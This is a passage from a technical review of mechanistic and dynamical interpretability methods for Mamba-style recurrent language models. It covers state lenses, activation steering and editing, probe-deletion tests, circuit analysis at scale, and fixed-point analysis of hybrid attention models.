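Mohan and colleagues attribute much of the bottleneck to the bias of the step-size projection, a learned constant that sets a baseline for how fast each channel forgets. The layer adds an input-dependent term to the bias, which moves the channel above or below that baseline, and the softplus function turns the sum into a step size. When the step size is small, softplus is nearly exponential, so raising the bias by 1 multiplies the step size by about 2.7 and shortens a memory of 1,000 tokens to about 370.

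Their intervention did not change the bias, however. They selected the 668 of the layer's 768 activation subspaces whose values varied most across texts. Each subspace here is a single coordinate of a weighted sum of hidden states. They set the selected subspaces to zero one at a time and measured the loss in next-token accuracy. They then multiplied the 435 subspaces whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 2 percent by 5, and another 155 whose removal made little difference by 2. Across seven models and six benchmarks, performance improved by an average of 8.27 percent without tuning for individual tasks, though several cases showed no gain.

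The results for the original Mamba are hard to reconcile. Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 23.32 percent over the six benchmarks, but a largest improvement of 17.5 percent, on the instruction-following test IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value, so one figure may be a relative change and the other a difference in percentage points. In a separate comparison of steering targets, the chosen intervention left IFEval accuracy at the 72.5 percent baseline, while all the alternatives lowered it. The comparison supports choosing layer 20 only because it was the one place where steering did no harm.

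It is also unclear how closely the steered subspaces relate to the step size Δ. Mohan and colleagues call them "delta-sensitive" but chose them by how much the activations varied, not by how they responded to a change in Δ. Rescaling them might help for reasons unrelated to memory. A researcher could test the bias itself by changing only that constant and checking whether the model's memory and predictions change as expected.

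Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified Mamba from scratch, with seven changes aimed at the bottleneck. It did better on long-context tests, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test each change separately. They caution that the approach may not extend to other architectures or to very large models, and say it is unclear whether it would help with tasks such as large-scale reasoning.

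### Turning the recurrent state into words

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens from the residual stream to Mamba's recurrent state to try to read the state's contents. Gurnee and colleagues had introduced the lens for transformers earlier that year. It multiplies an activation by an averaged matrix of derivatives and converts the result into a ranking of words.

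They fitted a separate lens for each layer as follows.

1. Run the model on 1,000 passages from WikiText-103, each of at most 128 tokens.
2. Add up the vectors that the last layer produces over the tokens of a passage. Call the sum $Z$.
3. At each token $t$, compute the derivative of $Z$ with respect to the layer's state $s_t$. Only the current and later tokens contribute, because the state can't affect earlier ones.
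4. Average these derivatives over tokens and passages to get one matrix for the layer.

To read a state, they compute

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t}\right], \qquad r = J s_t$$

and pass $r$ through the model's own final normalization and output weights, as if it were a last-layer vector. The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary. No step uses labeled examples of the concepts that the lens is later supposed to find.

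The derivative runs through the layer's later states as well as its current output, so it includes the decay factors of the tokens that follow. Information that the state keeps for longer has more chances to affect $Z$. But the lens leaves out the first 16 tokens and the last token of each passage, so it can't measure effects more than about 110 tokens away. Most of the influence of a direction with a time constant of 1,000 tokens lies beyond that range.

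Like fixed-point analysis, this method replaces a nonlinear network with a matrix of derivatives. But Wang and Reid linearize around the states the model passes through on ordinary text, whether or not those states are near rest, and they study how a state affects the model's later output rather than the next state. Their approach avoids the search for slow points, but it gives no time constants and doesn't describe how the state evolves.

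Averaging can also hide effects that depend on context. If a direction in the state raises the score of "Canada" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens can't detect it. The lens also applies the matrix to the whole state, whereas a strict linear approximation would apply it to the difference from a reference state and add the output at that state. The lens therefore can't serve as a simplified simulation of the network, and its usefulness as a readout has to be established by testing.

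State lenses are practical for the largest original Mamba. Each lens has 2,560 rows and 81,920 columns, or about 210 million entries, and all 63 take up about 53 gigabytes. Storing the effects between layers at a single token would take about a thousand times as much space. Wang and Reid also fitted lenses to part of Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid of attention and Mamba-2 layers with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time.

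### What the state lens recovered

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. For example, to name the country bordering the state that contains the Space Needle, the model must work out "Seattle" on the way to "Canada". For each prompt, they took the concept's best rank across all layers. Their score is 1 if the concept always ranks first and 0 if it never enters the top 100. A concept that always ranked tenth would score about 0.5.

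The table gives the scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The control in the last column shuffles the coordinates of the state before applying the lens.

| Task | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, tuned lens | Recurrent state | Both combined | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.446 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
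| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.279 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

On order of operations, the same kind of lens scored 0.795 on the state and 0.460 on the residual stream. That gap somewhat overstates the state's advantage, because the tuned lens scored 0.666 on the residual stream. The state still beat every residual readout on all six tasks, and it beat the residual Jacobian lens when both could use only the middle half of the layers. In Mamba-1, the original version, the better of two state lenses beat the residual lens on five of the six tasks. It did so on five tasks in one version of Mamba-3 and four in another.

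The state also held some concepts more steadily than the residual stream did. On the Space Needle question, the state lens at layer 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed the words about the northern border, then returned at the end. But for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end and never entered the state lens's top 100. The model answered both questions correctly, so it does not keep every intermediate concept in the state.

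For a more systematic test of memory, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. Over the last quarter of each list, the state lenses' top five guesses included an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1 and 6.7 in Mamba-2. In Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, the residual lens found 2.1. A transformer keeps its earlier tokens in a cache that the lens doesn't read, so the lower count doesn't show that Pythia remembers less. The counts also depend heavily on how many layers have lenses. When only some of Mamba-1's layers had them, its count was 0.3.

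### Readable, but hard to edit

A lens may read out a concept that plays no part in the computation. To check, Wang and Reid changed the state along the directions that the lens associates with particular words, at every token of the prompt and in the middle half of the layers.

The method from the transformer work, coordinate exchange, swaps how much of a source word and a target word an activation contains. If the activation already has more of the target than of the source, the swap makes things worse. Wang and Reid therefore proposed a version that always pushes towards the target:

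$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

where $x$ is the state, and $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors for the source and the target.

In the simpler test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit counted as a success if the target entered the model's top five predictions for the next word. In the harder test, the edit replaced an intermediate concept, and the model had to give the answer that followed from the new concept. For example, if the edit turned Einstein into Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer was "Isaac". The table shows the results when Wang and Reid edited only the recurrent state.

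| Model | Naming the target: exchange | Naming the target: guarded edit | Answer from the new concept: exchange | Answer from the new concept: guarded edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 31 of 446 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 1 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5B | 7 of 728 | 662 of 728 | 1 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0 of 621 | 489 of 621 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 90 |

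The guarded edit made the models produce the target word far more often, while random edits of the same size almost never did. But the guarded edit rarely made them use the new concept. Often they output the edited concept itself, such as "Newton". Without any edit, the three Mamba models gave the requested answer on 1 of the 90 questions, and only Mamba-3 clearly improved on that. Editing the state and the residual stream together reduced Mamba-3's successes from 16 to none.

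Some of these failures may have occurred because the models couldn't answer questions about the substituted concepts even without an edit, which Wang and Reid didn't test. The models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly (49 for Nemotron). The guarded edit also changes the state by a different amount than the exchange does, so a larger change may partly explain its advantage. When Wang and Reid limited each edit of Mamba-2's state to a small fixed fraction of the state's size, the target reached the top five in only 49 of 335 trials, although its rank improved in 332.

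They also removed, at each token, up to ten of the lens directions that best described Mamba-2's state, in all 33 layers of the middle band. The model kept all 37 of its originally correct answers, while the same kind of deletion in the residual stream left 22. This may mean that the model doesn't rely on the part of the state that the lens can read, but Jiang's results suggest that this kind of test can't settle the question.

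### What a deleted direction proves

Jiang fine-tuned the pretrained Mamba-130M on sequences of 40 symbols, using tasks with known hidden variables, such as parity and the depth of nested brackets. Grazzi and colleagues proved that Mamba models cannot compute parity for strings of arbitrary length, but a model can still learn it at a fixed length. Jiang trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the hidden variable from a layer's residual stream, and then deleted the direction each probe found.

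Deleting a probe's direction made little difference in any layer on parity or on combining permutations. On bracket depth, deleting it at layer 19 lowered accuracy by 46 points on average, though the result varied a lot between training runs. Deleting it at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate, lowered accuracy by less than one point. The layer from which a variable is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where the model is most sensitive to this deletion.

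Jiang's main objection is that the deletion doesn't remove the information. In smaller models trained from scratch, a new probe fitted after the deletion was nearly always as accurate as the old one. Suppose a layer stores the parity $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read the parity perfectly. If later layers use the second copy, the model does as well as before. If they use the first, the model fails, although the information is still there. So neither a small drop in performance nor a large one shows whether the model needs the variable.

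A more thorough test deletes a direction, fits a new probe, deletes that probe's direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. In Mamba-130M, deleting about 255 of the 768 directions this way reduced accuracy above chance on parity by 89 percent, while deleting 256 random directions reduced it by about 1 percent. On bracket depth, the reductions were 71 and 10 percent. Some information about parity remained, since a fresh probe still reached 63.5 percent accuracy, where chance is 50.

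Jiang also tested whether the residual stream was sufficient by taking pairs of sequences with different answers, copying the residual-stream activation at the queried position from one run into the other, and measuring how much of the difference in the score for the right answer this restored. At layer 22 of Mamba-130M, the copy restored 97.5 percent of the difference on parity and 98.4 percent on bracket depth. Layers are numbered from 0 to 23, so only one layer remains after the copy. The result shows that the answer is almost finished by then, but it gives little evidence about how the earlier layers computed it or what the recurrent state contributed.

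These results also affect how researchers should test a dynamical account. One test of whether a model uses a slow direction is to delete it and measure the lost accuracy, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did something similar with the modifier directions of their sentiment GRU. In a model with thousands of channels, many directions may well encode the same quantity, some of them slow and some constantly refreshed by lower layers. Before concluding anything from such a deletion, an analyst should fit a new probe to the altered state, which takes little computation, to check whether the quantity is gone.

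## Does dynamical analysis share the scaling problem of circuit analysis?

An analysis method can fail to scale in two ways. Its computations may need more time or memory than is available as a model grows, or they may finish without giving a person an explanation of what the model does. Circuit analysis has largely overcome the first problem but not the second.

### The record of circuit analysis

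The best-known early circuit in a language model, which picks the right name to finish a sentence, came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) applied the same tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind transformer with 70 billion parameters, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model has to work out the right answer and then give its letter, and the second step is surprisingly hard for language models. When they had to give the letter, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent, about chance, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 percent.

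Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with a feed-forward block and 64 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. That makes 5,200 components. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so one run of the model is enough to calculate how much each contributes directly to the score of the right letter. 45 components, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks, supplied 80 percent of the total positive contribution. Lieberum and colleagues then ran the model on one question while replacing the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs on another question with a different answer. The model mostly gave the second question's letter.

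The tools ran without trouble at 70 billion parameters, but the explanation was incomplete. Some heads look from the last token to the label of the right answer and copy its letter. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the signals these heads use to find the label into three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that the signals meant "the Nth item in the list". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to half of the lost performance, so the heads must also depend on the particular letters. A short program described the heads roughly, but they concluded that a more detailed account probably meant "sticking with the unabstracted linear algebra itself". They did not study how the model knows which answer is right, and they called the manual work "very labor intensive".

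Later methods automated more of the search. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with a more interpretable substitute, then graphs the steps behind the model's output on a chosen prompt. It demonstrates the method on simple behaviors of an 18-layer model. Anthropic researchers who used such graphs in 2025 estimated that they gave what the researchers judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they highlighted were successes. Each graph explains one prompt, so even a successful graph doesn't establish what the model does on other prompts. People also still have to interpret the graphs, a step that the LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes as "bottlenecked by manual analysis". The circuit that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in Mamba was also incomplete.

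### Few dimensions, however many units

The main reason to expect dynamical analysis to scale better is that it describes the state as a whole, while circuit analysis lists components, and larger models have more of them. A line attractor can be described in one sentence whether the network has 256 units or 2,560, and training seems to tend toward such compact structures. In the sentiment networks, two or three directions held most of the variance, and classifiers with N classes used N−1 directions.

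But Chinchilla, a transformer, compressed its task in much the same way. In the head with the largest direct effect, the signals for the four labels formed a tetrahedron, the shape that Aitken and colleagues found for four news topics. Both fit in three dimensions because four points measured from their average span at most three. The classifiers' compression may therefore come from the narrow task, in which case it gives dynamical analysis no special advantage.

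The number of dimensions also grows with the number of quantities the network has to remember. A hundred independent quantities can be described in a list of a hundred entries, but they form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact. The recurrent networks had some interactions, such as negation in the sentiment GRU and the LSTM unit that controlled how long other units held a noun's number, but neither network seems to have had interactions between most pairs. The length of a description for a language model therefore probably lies between the number of quantities and the number of pairs. The compression may also be weaker in networks that predict text, as it was in the character-level model of Foerster and colleagues.

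### Fifteen tasks in one network

Even if a model needs many mechanisms, it may build them from a few parts. The best evidence for this comes from *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024), which trained a recurrent network of 128 units on 15 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. The network received a signal for when to wait and when to respond, two directions on a circle, and a rule input that identified the current task. In one task, it had to remember a direction through a delay and then respond in that direction, or in the opposite direction in the "anti" version.

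They started with a network of 256 units trained only on the first of these tasks. During the delay, its state sat on a ring of slow points, and its position on the ring stored the remembered direction. The ring lay in dimensions that did not affect the output, so the network could remember without responding. When the signal to respond came, a ring appeared in dimensions that did affect the output. To find out whether this was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from its "wait" value to its "respond" value in small steps and searched for fixed points at each step. They found a ring every time, so the network had one ring that rotated.

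The same technique showed that tasks share structures. In the 15-task network, two tasks that required remembering a category used the same pair of stable points, and several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable pieces dynamical motifs. Similar groupings of tasks appeared across 48 combinations of design choices, with three networks trained for each. Silencing the units behind a motif hurt performance mostly on the tasks that used it.

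They also tested reuse by training networks on other tasks and then teaching them the "anti" memory task. For this second step, they froze all existing weights and trained only the input vector that indicated the new task.

| Earlier training | Relevant motifs it supplied | Learning the "anti" memory task |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Reversing a direction, remembering a direction | Fast |
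| Two selected tasks | Reversing a direction, remembering a direction | About as fast and as good |
| Two other tasks | Remembering a direction | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Much slower, or failed |

The second row is the strongest evidence for reuse, because two tasks with the right parts were about as useful as all 14.

A small network might share parts just to save space, so Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and found that they shared motifs too. This supports the claim that a description need not lengthen as units are added, but only when the tasks stay the same. People build larger language models to do more things, and in the 15-task networks new kinds of computation brought new motifs. Three of the 15 tasks had at least one stage that shared its motif with no other task. If a fifth of all new tasks did this, a thousand tasks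 would add roughly 200 motifs. That is still a long list, though far shorter than a list of the units in a large model.

Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks were modular because the tasks were modular. The 15 tasks combined a small set of operations, such as remembering, categorizing and reversing, and nobody knows whether predicting text can be divided into parts as neatly.

*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which includes the same 15 tasks, explains that fixed-point analysis works on them because the inputs stay constant within each stage of a task, as they never do in text. Driscoll and colleagues warn that their analysis may not capture tasks with continuously changing inputs. A language model also has no separate input that names its task, so an analyst can't move smoothly from one task to another as they did. Even in their networks, a smooth path between two tasks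 shows that they share a motif, but a break in the path doesn't rule this out, because another path might be smooth.

### Networks that remember without fixed points

Small recurrent networks trained on the same task often learn the same solution, in which case analyzing one explains the rest. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks of 128 units on each of three tasks, varying the random seed and the size of the starting weights. On each task, all 40 reached the solution that earlier studies had reported.

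They then trained more networks with a penalty for resembling the first solution. The penalty was high when a linear function of the new network's activity could predict the old network's activity. It excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, because any successful network must share that part. A second new network had to differ from both earlier ones. These networks learned the tasks without storing the answer at stable points.

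| Task | Ordinary networks | First penalized network | Second penalized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue names | Two line attractors | Oscillations around unstable points | Faster oscillations |
| Three-bit memory | Eight stable points at the corners of a cube | Oscillations, with no stable point for any of the eight memories | A point near each corner, none of them stable |
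| Remember a direction, then respond | A ring attractor | A rotating memory, with no ring | Oscillations, with poor performance |

A simple case shows how a memory can exist without a slow point to hold it. Suppose that two units form a point in the plane and that the network rotates this point by 0.1 radians at every token:

$$h_t = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 0.1 & -\sin 0.1 \\ \sin 0.1 & \cos 0.1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1}$$

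If the network starts at distance 1 from the origin and at angle $\theta$, then after $t$ tokens it is at angle $\theta + 0.1t$. We can recover $\theta$ by subtracting $0.1t$, or by comparing the state with a second rotation that started at a known angle. But the only fixed point is the origin, which stores nothing about $\theta$. The state moves by about 0.1 at every token, which gives $q \approx 0.005$, half a million times the usual cutoff of $10^{-8}$, so a slow-point search would miss the memory. The eigenvalues at the origin would reveal it, because they have size exactly 1 and therefore an infinite time constant.

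So the eigenvalues can remain useful when the fixed points store nothing. Qian and Pehlevan used both eigenvalues and fixed points to describe the penalized networks, but the descriptions were less tidy. In the cue task, a linear decoder could easily identify the relevant signal from an ordinary network's state, while the first penalized network needed a nonlinear decoder.

These networks are weak evidence that ordinary training would lead a language model away from fixed points, since it took a special penalty to produce them. They also usually did worse than ordinary networks under the conditions they had trained on, though they sometimes did better on harder tests. The second penalized network was moderately better than the ordinary ones at adding up signals and at the three-bit memory when the noise was high. The first was clearly better at remembering a direction when the noise was high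 and remembering took up a large share of the trial. Training on messier problems might therefore favor solutions of this kind. Qian and Pehlevan say their single-task experiments leave this open, and suggest trying networks that learn many tasks.

Convergence has exceptions besides the penalized networks. The GRU that Smith and colleagues trained alongside its linear approximation solved the three-bit memory task without saddles, and two groups found opposite behavior in LSTM language models at zero input. Architecture also affects which solutions are possible. A linear recurrent unit can have complex eigenvalues, so it could store information in a rotation, but the decay factors within a Mamba layer are positive real numbers, which can't produce rotation.

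### Whether motifs combine

Driscoll's networks reused motifs one at a time, as each task required. A language model would presumably need many at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) tests on a small scale whether motifs can combine into something larger.

A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, and each state produces output symbols with its own probabilities. Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks, given only random noise as input, to produce sequences with the same statistics as these models. In their simplest example, the model has two states and a 5 percent chance of switching at every step, so it stays in one state for 20 steps on average. One state almost always produces the first of three symbols, and the other almost always produces the third. They also tried chains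 of up to five states, a ring of four states, and three states that could each lead to any other.

Without input, the networks settled at a single fixed point. They did not have a stable point for each hidden state, with noise moving them from one to another, as one might expect. With noise, their state circled the fixed point along a closed loop. It lingered in slow regions, each of which favored one output symbol, until the noise pushed it into a zone that triggered a quick move to the next slow region. A small set of units, which Torre and colleagues call "kick neurons", started these moves.

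In the network that imitated a hidden Markov model with three fully connected states, the activity broke down into three copies of this loop, each linking a pair of slow regions. This is the clearest evidence here that a network can build a more complicated system by repeating one part. But if every pair of connected states needs its own loop, 10 fully connected states would need 45 loops and 50 would need 1,225. A person would need to understand the loop only once, but would still have to read a list of connections about as long as the hidden Markov model's transition table.

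The chains didn't follow this pattern. When Torre and colleagues increased the number of states in a chain from two to five, the networks represented the extra states by changing how the output weights lined up with the loop, without adding slow regions. Counting the slow regions would therefore give the wrong number of hidden states.

Torre and colleagues also write that linearizing around fixed points gives "limited insight" here, because the single fixed point doesn't explain the behavior under noise. They learned more by starting the network at many places along the loop and watching what it did over the next few steps. This was easy with networks of around 150 units, but it would also work on a larger model because it only needs short runs from states that the model visits.

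### Running the computation and understanding the result

Mamba's eigenvalues and fixed points take little computation to find. Dynamical analysis therefore scales at least as well as the tools that Lieberum and colleagues ran on Chinchilla, if scaling means only that the analysis can be run.

The remaining step is to find out what a slow direction or a ring stores. Driscoll and colleagues could see that a ring stored a stimulus direction because they had supplied that direction as an input. For a language model, nobody has a list of the quantities the state should contain. Even with known inputs, Driscoll and colleagues had to choose which structures to study. Up to hundreds of fixed points unrelated to the current stage of a task could move around in the state space, so they studied the one closest to where the state ended up. They also had to choose a threshold for dividing units into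 groups, which they acknowledged was arbitrary.

The same manual step slows circuit analysis, and people in both fields are trying to automate it. The LessWrong post tests the features in an attribution graph on prompts with varied concepts, then groups those that behave alike. On two easy examples, both circuits for recalling capital cities, its simplified graphs had modest average scores of 0.53 for how well they replace the full computation and 0.83 for completeness.

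The state lens of Wang and Reid might shorten dynamical analysis, because it turns a Mamba state into a ranking of words without labeled examples. An analyst could sort the entries of the state by how long they hold their values in a given text, then apply the lens to the slow and fast entries separately. If a layer's slow entries promoted words for the topic and its fast ones promoted likely next words, that would be a first description of what the layer's long-term memory is for. The description would cover only what the lens can express as words, which probably excludes things like whether a bracket is open. The analyst would need a separate test to find out whether the model uses what the lens finds.

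### When the state grows with the text

Some recent models mix recurrent layers with attention, which breaks an assumption behind everything above. In Nemotron 3.5, the hybrid that Wang and Reid tested, the attention layers cache a key and a value for every token so far. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they get from it.

Al Mubasher and Awad define the state of a system as the variables that, together with the present input, determine its future without the full past history. By that definition the cache belongs to the state. It can also be the larger part. The token vectors in Nemotron have 2,688 numbers. If an attention layer stored one key and one value of that width, it would add 5,376 numbers per token, and after 1,000 tokens this single layer would hold about as many numbers as the entire recurrent state of Mamba-2.8B.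 (Many models use narrower keys and values, which makes the cache several times smaller.)

Every update adds entries to the cache, so the state grows with every token. The whole system therefore has no fixed points, and the definition needs to change.

One option is to freeze the cache and look for fixed points of the recurrent layers alone:

$$h^* = F(h^*, C, x)$$

where $C$ is the cache that the model has built up from a particular text. This is a well-defined search, but the answer depends on the whole text in $C$ as well as on the repeated token $x$. In a pure Mamba model, the fixed point depended only on the token.

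Another option is to let the cache grow and ask whether the output settles. Consider a single attention layer without position information. It reads one early token and then $n$ copies of another token. If the early token's attention score is higher by $d$, its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^d}{e^d + n}$$

With $d = 5$, the early token gets 13 percent of the attention after 1,000 copies and 1.5 percent after 10,000. A recurrent direction with eigenvalue 0.999 keeps 37 percent after 1,000 tokens but less than 0.005 percent after 10,000. The layer approaches a single limit, as Mamba does, but the early token's share takes longer to halve each time, so its decay has no fixed time constant.

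A third option is to keep only the most recent tokens, say 4,000. This gives the cache a fixed size and makes the original definition usable again, but the eigenvalues become misleading. Each new token shifts every stored entry by one place, and an entry drops out after 4,000 tokens. If we consider only this shifting, any disturbance disappears after 4,000 steps, so all the update's eigenvalues are zero. The formula for the time constant therefore gives zero tokens, although the cache holds each entry perfectly for 4,000. A cache that never discards anything contains exactly the same information for the first 4,000 tokens, but its stored entries stay unchanged, so they have eigenvalue 1 and an infinite time constant.

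Eigenvalues can't show which stored tokens a later token will attend to, which is the important question for attention. Circuit analysis is better suited to this. The Chinchilla study, for example, found the heads that attended to the right label. A full account of a hybrid model would probably need both dynamical and circuit analysis, and a way to trace information passing between the recurrent state and the cache.

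Wang and Reid note that their combined readout of Nemotron is incomplete because it leaves out the cache. The cache may also help explain why their edits to Nemotron's recurrent state rarely produced the answer that followed from the new concept, since the old concept could have remained in the cache. Edits to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which have no such cache, worked no better, so the cache can't be the whole explanation. Editing the cached keys and values along with the recurrent state would show how much the cache contributes.
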